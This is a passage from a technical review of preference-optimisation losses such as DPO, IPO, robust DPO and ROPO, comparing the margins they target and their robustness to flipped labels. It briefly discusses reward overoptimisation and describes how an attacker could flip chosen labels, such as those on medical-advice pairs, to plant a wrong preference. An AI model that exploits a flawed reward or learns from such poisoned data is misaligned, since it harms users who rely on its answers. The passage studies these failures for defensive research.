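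*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later replicated the result on summaries of Reddit posts. It trained policies for two epochs and plotted their win rates, judged by a gold reward model, against the square root of the KL divergence. At β = 0.01, all but one of the earlier methods it tested overoptimised, including methods with extra regularisation. The paper's own method avoided the decline in win rate and kept the policy much closer to the reference model. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a reward model did the judging, so people might place the peak elsewhere.

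## Which losses give the margin a finite target?

DPO stops increasing a pair's margin only if the data contain labels favoring each response. With many labels, it stops at the log-odds of the preference probability p, but with one label it keeps increasing the margin indefinitely. Other proposed losses stop at different margins, and the simplest way to compare them is to work out where each one stops in these two cases. A pair with one label has an observed preference of 1, so its target is the same as for a pair on which all annotators agree.

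### IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* traces DPO's infinite margins to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Its alternative, IPO, replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The policy then maximises its average win rate against the responses in the data, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. (The paper writes τ for β.)

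The algebra is the same as for RLHF, with a response's average win rate w(y) in place of its reward. The best log-ratio gap is therefore

Δ = (w(y₁) − w(y₂))/β.

Suppose y₁ and y₂ are the only two responses and are equally common. Half the time y₁ meets a copy of itself and wins half of those comparisons. The rest of the time it meets y₂ and wins with probability p. So w(y₁) is 1/4 + p/2, w(y₂) is 1/4 + (1 − p)/2, and the difference is p − 1/2. This gives

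Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β).

Developers don't know the win rates, so Azar and colleagues derive a loss that needs only the labels. Each record enters the loss twice, once in each order. When the winner comes first, the target for the gap is 1/β, and when the loser comes first, the target is 0. If y₁ won, the two squared errors are (Δ − 1/β)² and Δ², which add up to 2(Δ − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. Up to a constant factor, the loss for the record is

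(Δ − 1/(2β))².

If y₂ won, the loss is (Δ + 1/(2β))². When a share p of annotators prefer y₁, the derivative of the average loss is 2Δ − (2p − 1)/β, which is zero at the gap given above, Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). Azar and colleagues prove that with more than two responses, the loss has the same best policy as the win-rate objective, provided both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

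For the pair with an 80% preference and β = 0.1, IPO stops at a gap of 3, which multiplies the reference model's odds by 20. If the pair has only one label, and it favors y₁, IPO stops at 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. The loss rises again beyond the target, so when the gap exceeds 5, training on a record in which y₁ won reduces it.

β also regains its influence on unanimous pairs. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response and everyone prefers y₁, the best IPO policy writes y₁ 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy would always write y₁ at both settings.

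At IPO's optimum, the margin βΔ is p − 1/2 rather than the log-odds, so applying the logistic function to it gives the wrong preference. For the 80% pair, the margin is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is 57%. Adding one half to the margin recovers the preference.

When pairs share responses, adding a label that agrees with the others can shrink the margins under the squared loss. Suppose y₁ beat y₂ and y₂ beat y₃, with β = 0.1. IPO can give both pairs their target of 5, which puts y₁ ahead of y₃ by 10. A third label, in which y₁ beat y₃, agrees with the other two, but its target is also 5, so the gap of 10 counts as an error. Minimizing the loss over all three pairs reduces the lead of y₁ over y₃ to 6.7 and the other two gaps to 3.3. Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length and point out that the extra evidence should have increased confidence in the ranking.

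### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, keeps the logistic loss but doesn't fully trust the labels. It treats each recorded winner as the true winner with probability 1 − ε, a standard technique called label smoothing. If the annotator preferred y₁, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Conservative DPO smooths the labels by treating each one as wrong with probability ε. If a pair has one label, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is log 9, or about 2.20, for ε = 0.1. If a pair has many labels and a fraction p of them favor one response, smoothing changes the target probability from p to p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. With p = 0.8 and the same ε, the target is 0.74 and the best margin is 1.05, compared with 1.39 without smoothing.

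Smoothing also resists overshooting much less than IPO does. As the margin m becomes very large, the derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to m levels off near ε, while IPO's derivative keeps growing with the distance from the target.

The right ε depends on how closely the policy fits individual labels. Suppose every pair has p = 0.8 and one label. If the policy memorises the labels, ε = 0.2 gives every margin the correct size of 1.39, though a fifth of the margins have the wrong sign. If the policy instead averages over many similar pairs, the labels for those pairs already disagree, and the same ε reduces the margin from 1.39 to 0.75. A developer would therefore have to know how much the policy will memorise before choosing ε.

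### The three targets compared

The table gives the log-ratio gap at which each loss is lowest, with β = 0.1 throughout.

| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1, or one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 13.9 | 46.0 | infinite |
| IPO | 0 | 3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 22.0 |

IPO looks by far the most cautious in large part because the losses are compared at the same β. DPO and IPO convert preferences into gaps differently, so setting β = 0.1 for both gives them very different strengths of regularisation. IPO needs a β of about 0.022 to match DPO's gap of 13.9 for an 80% preference. Its gap for p = 0.6 is then 4.6, close to DPO's 4.1, and its gap for a unanimous pair is 23. After this adjustment, the two losses differ mainly on pairs where people nearly all agree.

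As the last column shows, when each pair has a single label, the gap is 5 for every pair under IPO and 22.0 under conservative DPO, in the label's direction. Like early stopping, a cap limits the policy's confidence equally on near-ties and on pairs where everyone agrees. To treat them differently, a loss needs information beyond the single label.

### Soft targets from graded scores

Some datasets record a score for each response as well as the winner. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the difference between the two scores, s, to set a separate target for each pair. They assume that the preference probability is σ(γs), where γ is a constant, and put this probability in place of 1 − ε in the loss above. The log-odds of σ(γs) are γs, so training stops at

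m = γs.

With γ = 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives a target margin of 1, which corresponds to a preference of 73%. A lead of half a point gives a margin of 0.25, or 56%, and equal scores give a margin of zero.

The method needs scores and a value of γ, which Kim and colleagues tuned on validation accuracy. The scores in UltraFeedback are GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10, and those in SHP come from Reddit users' positive and negative votes. Neither measures the share of people who would prefer one response to the other, so the target's accuracy depends on the assumed link between scores and preferences. For data without scores, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating s from how different the two texts are. In UltraFeedback, the two responses in a pair tended to be less similar when their scores differed more, but with a lot of variation.

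They trained two Gemma models and compared them on MT-Bench:

| Model | Preference data | Before training | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On SHP, DPO made the larger model worse, while margin matching improved it. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because human preferences are noisier than GPT-4's. The gains on UltraFeedback are much smaller. Another of their experiments indicates that a score difference of 0.1 can mean very little. Removing the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal scores lowered DPO's result for Gemma 7B from 7.40 to 6.93, but removing 42% of the pairs lowered it only to 7.03. If the scores were precise, removing so few ties would be unlikely to hurt more than removing nearly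 half the data.

In the third epoch on UltraFeedback, the DPO model's margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell. The margin-matched model, trained with soft targets, kept moderate margins and its score improved. Its predicted preferences were also much better calibrated on a set of existing preference datasets, and its accuracy on RewardBench was 75.6%, compared with 73.0% for DPO.

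### How a separate reward model limits the margin

Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, which may seem to conflict with their view that an underfitted reward model protects RLHF from extreme policies.

The two claims are compatible because the proof doesn't cover pairs whose best-fitting rewards are infinite, and because it compares exact optima, which developers never reach. In RLHF, developers can stop training the reward model early or regularise it, and then train the policy for as long as they like. Suppose they stop when the reward difference for a pair is 2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's gap is then 20, and further policy training doesn't change that optimum. A DPO policy also passes through a margin of 2, but the margin keeps growing if training continues.

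A finite reward difference can still be wrong. If the reward model has learned nothing except that pair's label, the value of 2 reflects only when its training stopped. The reward model adds information when it has learned from many similar pairs that 80% of people prefer this kind of response.

### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues bring this benefit to DPO without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r and use it to score the responses in the dataset. They then train the policy to match the differences between the scores, with the loss

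(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)².

The loss is lowest when the margin equals the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which is finite for any ordinary reward model. The loss doesn't use the preference label, so developers can include unlabelled pairs. If the pairs cover every possible response and the policy is flexible enough, minimizing the loss gives the best RLHF policy for that reward model. IPO is the special case where the reward is always 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, apart from a factor of two in β.

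The reward model could be wrong, so a second version uses several. In theory, the policy should maximise its improvement over the reference model under whichever reward model scores that improvement lowest. In training, each batch uses the reward model that best matches the policy's current implicit rewards. The loss also includes a penalty, with weight γ, on the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. This divergence is large when the policy rarely generates responses that the reference model often generates.

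Fisch and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to ordinary DPO, without a reward model. In a simplified analysis of one pair with one label, where the preferred response's probability is fixed, this "pessimistic DPO" stops at a margin of log(β/γ − 1), which is 2.2 when β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. A stopping tolerance gives a formula of the same form, because the penalty contributes a constant gradient of size γ that pushes the rejected response's log-probability back up.

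The experiments tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a small PaLM 2 model. A reward model trained on human preferences served as an oracle, used first to relabel all the pairs and later to evaluate the results. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the longer summary won in between 20% and 80% of them, depending on the set. In the full relabelled data the longer summary won 61% of the time, so a set in which it wins only 20% of the time teaches the policy a misleading preference for short summaries. The ensemble used five reward models trained on subsets with different shares of long winners.

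When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used distillation scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble usually did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from one reward model did best. These comparisons are fairer than most because Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 for each DPO variant and tuned IPO over a wide range. But a single model labeled all the pairs, so the experiment tests the effect of a skewed selection of pairs more than the effect of disagreement between people.

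Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, and IPO didn't match them. Pessimistic DPO and IPO both give the margin a finite target, which suggests that the improvement from distillation came from what the reward models had learned and not from the finite target. Fisch and colleagues also found that policies trained on data favouring short summaries often matched ensemble members trained on data favouring long ones. Developers would have to suspect a particular bias before they could build such an ensemble.

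On Anthropic's helpfulness data, used without added skew, the differences were small. According to a Gemini judge, the ensemble policy beat the starting model on 65.8% of prompts and DPO did so on 64.2%. In a direct comparison, the ensemble beat DPO 49.7% to 46.9%, with the rest tied. Distillation from one reward model drew with DPO, at 48.2% each.

### DRDO

Nath and colleagues, who argue that DPO underfits near-ties, distill rewards differently in DRDO (Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization). They add a small linear layer to the policy that outputs a reward for each response, and train the differences between these rewards to match those of a separate reward model. DRDO doesn't use the implicit reward, or a reference model during policy training.

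A second term in the loss trains the policy's probabilities:

−α(1 − p_w)^γ log [π(y_w|x)/(1 − π(y_l|x))].

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, α and γ are constants, and p_w is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the policy. The distillation term has a finite target, but it applies to the output of the new layer. The second term falls towards zero as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it has no finite target for a pair with one label.

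Nath and colleagues intend the factor (1 − p_w)^γ to keep training active when preferences are ambiguous. But p_w measures how the policy ranks the two responses and doesn't depend on how many people agreed, so a near-tie and a unanimous pair with the same log-probabilities and label get the same factor. In the running example, the two log-probabilities start at −46 and −40. If the label favours the first response, p_w is 0.002 and the factor is almost 1. If it favours the second, p_w is 0.998 and, with γ = 2, the factor is about 0.000006.

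The reported results are nevertheless strong. Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained on the full data and on two subsets, one of pairs with confident annotators and very different responses, and one of pairs with unsure annotators and similar responses.

| Training data | DRDO's win rate against DPO | DRDO's win rate against ensemble distillation |
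|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Confident labels, different responses | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Unsure labels, similar responses | 79.8% | 79.0% |

DRDO's advantage over DPO is about the same on the confident and unsure subsets, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that DRDO wins because it handles weak preferences better.

The size of DRDO's advantage is also doubtful. GPT-4o chose human-written summaries over DRDO's 52.8% of the time and over DPO's 58.5% of the time. If its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, DRDO would beat DPO about 56% of the time, not 80%. On AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DRDO won 61.6% of comparisons with DPO. Nath and colleagues also report win rates averaging above 70% for the larger models on UltraFeedback, but the judge was the reward model that DRDO had been trained to imitate.

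### Chi-squared preference optimization

The methods so far change the target for the margin. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead change how far the policy moves to reach it. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Chi-squared preference optimization replaces it with

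β(z + log z).

This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of z over the policy's responses, while the KL divergence depends on the average of log z, so the chi-squared divergence penalises a very large ratio far more.

The logistic loss stays the same, so with many labels the target for the difference between the two implicit rewards is still the log-odds of p, but the policy that this target implies changes. The table shows how much the policy multiplies a response's probability at β = 0.1 for a given reward lead over another response whose probability hasn't changed.

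| Reward lead | Preference | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 148 | 4.5 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 1,048,576 | 12.3 |
| 2.77 | 94% | 1.1 × 10¹² | 25.5 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 43.2 |

The ratio z grows exponentially with the reward under DPO, but roughly in proportion to it under the chi-squared version, where the z term is much larger than the log z term when z is large. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the chi-squared version multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. The limit in DPO is e^(R/β).

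The change works in only one direction, because log z dominates when z is small and the policy can still make a rejected response exponentially less likely. A pair with one label would therefore still have an infinite target. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues clip the difference between the implicit rewards at 2R. Beyond that value, the loss is flat and training on the pair stops.

The earlier example of overoptimisation shows why limiting the ratio helps. There, the implicit reward was wrong only for the rare third response, but at β = 0.1 the KL-regularised policy almost always wrote it, so its average true reward was −1.99. With the same implicit rewards and β, the chi-squared policy writes the second response, which is the best, 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.70. But at β = 0.01, the chi-squared policy would write the third response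 94% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method. Let π* be any policy to which you want to compare the trained policy, and let C be the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π* writes. If π* always writes a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time, C is 100. With n preference records and a suitable β, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

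V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V limits the size of the differences between implicit rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as much data halves the bound. The important part is that C depends only on π*, so the trained policy should do about as well as any policy that stays close to the data. The corresponding results for DPO depend on the least well-covered policy that the model could represent, and a few rare responses with mistaken rewards can spoil the result.

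The guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, and that the policy can represent the optimum. The best β also depends on C, which developers don't know. The factor e^(2R) is about 10,000 if rewards range widely enough to produce a 99% preference. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how many labels to collect.

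Huang and colleagues also prove that, for general policies, adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, as pessimistic DPO and similar losses do, isn't enough to give the same guarantee. A later theoretical paper, *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the logistic loss in the chi-squared method with a squared error between probabilities to handle corrupted or privacy-protected labels.

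### What a finite target gives up

A cap on the gap limits the effect of strong preferences whether they are real or accidents of sampling. If 99% of people reject a response because it contains dangerous instructions, DPO's best gap at β = 0.1 is 46, compared with 13.9 for an 80% preference. IPO's gaps are 4.9 and 3, so the policy treats the two pairs much more similarly.

The cap can also stop the policy from favouring the response that people prefer. In the running example, the reference model is about 400 times as likely to write the second response as the first, a log-probability gap of −6. With β = 0.1 and an 80% preference for the first response, the best IPO policy is still 20 times as likely to write the second. Even if everyone preferred the first response, the second would remain 2.7 times as likely. To favour the first response, IPO needs a β below 0.083 if the preference is unanimous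 and below 0.05 if it is 80%. Conservative DPO with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 makes the first response about 86 times as likely as the second at an 80% preference.

Whether the cap is worth this loss depends on how many labels each pair has. With one label per pair, the data don't show which preferences are strong, so a cap discards little useful information. With many labels per pair, DPO's target is already finite for most pairs, and the cap mainly distorts it. Scores and reward models are more promising because they can give strong and weak preferences different targets, but their errors carry over to the policy.

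### IPO and conservative DPO against DPO

In the more recent direct comparison, by Gopalan and colleagues in 2025, IPO beat DPO by 4.6 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. However, multiple-choice accuracy only indirectly measures how well a policy has learned people's preferences.

DPO won in 2024 when Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 |
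| DPO | 7.40 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 7.12 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | 7.12 |
| IPO | 6.50 |
| Margin matching | 7.53 |

Conservative DPO and margin matching use the same form of loss with a finite target, but differ in whether that target varies from pair to pair. Their order in the table fits the results of Fisch and colleagues, where the methods that gained most over DPO also used extra information about each pair. But removing ties changed the scores enough to show that MT-Bench differences of a few tenths aren't reliable here.

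IPO's deficit of 0.9 points is harder to attribute to chance. The cause may be its finite target, or it may be the choice of β, since a value that suits DPO gives IPO a much smaller gap. In the 2024 experiments by Devanathan and colleagues, tuning β was enough to remove IPO's decline with more human-labelled data.

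## How much do wrong labels hurt, and can the loss correct for them?

Capping the margin limits the influence of wrong and right labels alike. A developer who knows roughly how often annotators make mistakes could try to correct for those mistakes in the loss. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes and on how many labels the policy can average over.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) describes two kinds of noise. The first is label flips at a fixed rate ε. The second is uncertainty, where annotators choose the better response with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/ω). Here r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards of the better and worse responses, and ω is the same noise scale as s in the discussion of β. Uncertain annotators choose the worse response most often when the two rewards are close. The table gives the share of labels that favour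 the worse response.

| Reward lead | Flips, ε = 0.1 | Uncertainty, ω = 1 | Uncertainty, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 38% | 44% |
| 1.39 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 4.6 | 10% | 1% | 9% |

At ω = 1, the Bradley–Terry model already predicts the uncertainty in the labels, so there is nothing to correct. Adjusting β can correct for any other value of ω, but it can't correct for flipped labels.

### What flips do to the target

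If a share p of people prefer the first response and flips occur at rate ε, the share of recorded labels that favour it is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Flips therefore pull every preference towards one half by the factor 1 − 2ε. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO's best policy predicts this distorted share instead of p. With many labels per pair and ε = 0.1, the best margins are:

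| True preference p | Recorded share | Best margin without flips | Best margin with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | infinite | 2.20 |

Flips at a rate below one half never change which response has the larger margin, but they shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. Conservative DPO on clean labels has the same targets as DPO on flipped labels, because its smoothing has the same effect as flips. If the labels already contain flips, the smoothing shrinks the margin a second time, from 1.05 to 0.81 for the 80% pair.

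If each pair has only one label, a flip instead reverses the target from +∞ to −∞. For a pair with p = 0.8, randomly flipping 10% of labels raises the chance that its only label favours the less popular response from 20% to 26%. Flips therefore make the policy wrong about more pairs without making it less confident, whereas with many labels per pair they make it too cautious.

### How many flips can the ranking survive?

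In a simplified setting, Im and Li prove that a policy can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite a high flip rate. Each prompt is a vector of d numbers (the model's last hidden state), and the vectors form two clusters on a sphere. There are two one-token responses, and people prefer one for prompts in the first cluster and the other for prompts in the second. The proof covers a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

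Let N be the number of records and γ a measure of how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N) ),

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ),

where c is a constant. For d = 512, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, so the guarantee is strong only for concentrated clusters. The number of records needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Going from 10% flips to 40% therefore requires about 16 times as many.

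The reason is easiest to see at the start of training, when all margins are zero. Every record then has the same weight, so the policy moves in the average direction of the labels. Flipped labels shrink that average to 1 − 2ε times its clean size but don't change its direction. The ranking stays correct as long as the reduced average is large compared with the sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. As ε approaches 1/2, the average shrinks toward zero, and the expected error rate rises almost linearly to one half.

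This result concerns the sign of the margin and doesn't establish that its size is right. It covers only the early part of training, before the policy could fit individual flipped labels.

Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or don't fit some behaviour. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in five-point steps and averaged ten runs with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1). Accuracy on held-out statements stayed close to its level without flipped labels up to a fairly high flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", but soon began to fall almost linearly for "desire to remove safety precautions".

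They attribute the difference to the distance between the model's representations of the two kinds of statement. The table gives the distance between the average representations.

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On both behaviours, flipped labels hurt the instruction-tuned model least and the smallest model most, as the theory predicts. But these datasets are close to ideal for averaging, because a single distinction decides every label for a behaviour, so thousands of correct labels can outweigh the flipped ones. Preferences between open-ended answers rarely depend on a single distinction.

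The theorem also assumes that flips are independent. Im and Li expect a higher error rate if an attacker chooses which labels to flip, though they don't prove it. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, 12 of them about medical advice. Random flips at a 10% rate would hit about one of the 12. An attacker who can flip ten labels could flip ten of the 12, and a policy that can recognise medical questions would then learn the wrong preference for them, while its accuracy on everything else might not change.

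### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss that, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss and L(m) for the new one. A clean record favouring y₁ arrives intact with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε, so L has to satisfy

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = ℓ(m).

A clean record favouring y₂ gives the same equation with the sign of m reversed. Solving the pair of equations gives

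L(m) = [ (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

We can check this by substituting L back in. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and the coefficients of ℓ(m) add up to ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε) = 1.

The formula becomes simpler because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Robust DPO's loss is

ℓ(m) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) m,

while conservative DPO's is ℓ(m) + εm. Both methods start from the same worry about wrong labels and then change the loss in opposite directions. Conservative DPO trusts each label less. Robust DPO trusts each label more, to make up for the signal that the flips have cancelled.

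With many labels per pair, robust DPO does what it promises. These are the best margins for the 80% pair when the developer knows ε:

| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

Chowdhury and colleagues also limit how far the trained policy's parameters can be from the best ones. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d parameters, and n records that cover all the features well, the error is at most of the order of

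(1/(gβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where g is the smallest slope the logistic function takes over the margins that the policy can produce. The shortfall in average reward is of the same order.

| Flip rate | Error bound, relative to clean labels | Labels needed for the same bound | Constant added to each record's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 0.75 |
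| 0.4 | 5 times | 25 times | 2 |

The last column is ε/(1 − 2ε), and it is where the trouble starts.

### The price of removing the bias

Robust DPO gives each record DPO's weight, σ(−m), plus the constant ε/(1 − 2ε), so the weight never approaches zero. At ε = 0.4 the constant is 2, four times the weight of 0.5 that DPO gives a record at the start of training.

For a pair with one label, DPO's loss levels off at zero as the margin m grows, while robust DPO's loss falls without limit. In the one-pair calculation used earlier, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 reaches a margin of about 21 in the training time DPO takes to reach 5. From there, robust DPO's margin grows in proportion to training time, while DPO's grows with the logarithm of training time. If the label was flipped, robust DPO moves the policy just as far in the wrong direction.

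Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive on flipped records too, but reply that the updates are right on average. That is true, but it helps only if the policy has to give many records a common answer, as in the length example, where the policy couldn't distinguish between 100 pairs. If it can memorise each label, the updates don't average out across records. Robust DPO removes the bias that flips cause but makes overfitting worse.

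The error bound doesn't show this because it assumes bounded parameters, and therefore bounded margins. It also becomes very loose if large margins are allowed. The slope g is 0.16 if margins can't exceed 1.39 but 0.00005 if they can reach 10, which makes the bound about 3,500 times larger. Because the bound contains √(d/n), it is also of little use for a policy with far more adjustable parameters than labels.

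In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only the pairs whose rewards clearly differed. They then flipped 40% of the labels and ran robust DPO with the correct ε.

| Training | Average reward, 400 steps | Average reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
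| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO recovered all the performance lost to flipped labels, and conservative DPO performed worse than plain DPO, as the targets above would suggest. The conditions were favourable, though. Sentiment is one simple distinction, and 1,000 steps of 16 records is only 1.6 passes through the 10,000 training pairs, so the model had little time to memorise them.

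The same correction works for a separate reward model. With 40% of labels flipped, PPO reached an average reward of 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a smoothed one and 0.94 with a debiased one.

### Giving less weight to labels the policy contradicts

DPO's weight is largest when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. If the label is right, that is where the policy has most to learn. If somebody flipped it, DPO pays the most attention to the worst data. Liang and colleagues therefore add a term to the DPO loss, giving

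(4α/(1 + α)²) · [ ℓ(m) + ασ(−m) ].

The added term levels off when the policy is very wrong about a record, so its gradient vanishes there. They use α = 14 in their main experiments. The two methods then weight a record as follows:

| Margin m for the recorded winner | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

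The paper proves that the added term on its own is noise-tolerant, meaning that label flips at a rate below one half don't change its best policy. This is because the best margin under the term is infinite for any majority, however small. The strength of the preference therefore has no effect on the target either, so a 51% preference gets the same target as a unanimous one.

Keeping some of the DPO loss makes the target finite again if there are many labels. For the 80% pair, the target is 3.8, and flipping 10% of the labels lowers it to 3.3. This drop is proportionally smaller than DPO's, from 1.39 to 1.05, but 3.8 and 3.3 are both far above the correct margin.

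ROPO also discards the 20% of records with the highest loss partway through training. To replace the lost prompts, it samples new responses from the policy and adds pairs in which the original response is labeled as better than the new one. Liang and colleagues compared the whole procedure with other losses after flipping 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 judged the summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) against reference summaries, and the chat answers against those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell shows the win rate in percent, first with no added flips and then with 40% of labels flipped.

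| Model and data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 → 82.7 | 76.3 → 58.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 | 91.1 → 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8 → 65.8 | 65.1 → 62.1 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 75.4 → 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 → 49.6 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 79.0 → 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 → 54.0 | 54.0 → 54.2 | 57.8 → 55.9 | 68.9 → 66.7 |
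| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1 → 44.7 | 52.2 → 48.2 | 49.8 → 49.9 | 55.9 → 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 → 35.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 | 54.8 → 46.0 | 78.8 → 79.2 |

Robust DPO beats DPO in all six rows with 40% flipped labels and loses to DPO in all six rows without flips. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that corrects a real bias but makes training noisier. However, its advantage is much smaller than in the film-review experiment.

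ROPO's performance drops the least when labels are flipped. It also leads by 16 to 22 points on TL;DR without any added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are already noisy, but the lead could also come from the new responses that ROPO trains on and the other methods don't.

For Mistral on UltraFeedback, the new loss alone scored 89.2% with no flipped labels and 86.3% with 40% flipped, a drop of 2.9 points compared with 7.9 for DPO. (The DPO figure without flips comes from a published model, not from a run in this experiment.) At 40% flips, discarding records as well raised the score by 1.7 points, and adding the new responses then lowered it by 0.4. The loss contributes more than the discarding step in these figures, although Liang and colleagues call discarding the most effective part.

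### Hard pairs look like flipped ones

Methods like ROPO judge labels by how well they agree with the policy, so they risk discarding correct labels that the policy hasn't learned yet. In the length example, some of the 20 exceptions to the preference for longer responses may be labelling mistakes, while in others the shorter response may really have been better. A policy that has so far learned only to favour length contradicts both kinds of label to the same degree.

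Liang and colleagues measured this with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Of the 20% of records with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when records were ranked by DPO loss. The ROPO loss is therefore better at finding flipped labels, but 40% of the records it would discard had unflipped labels.

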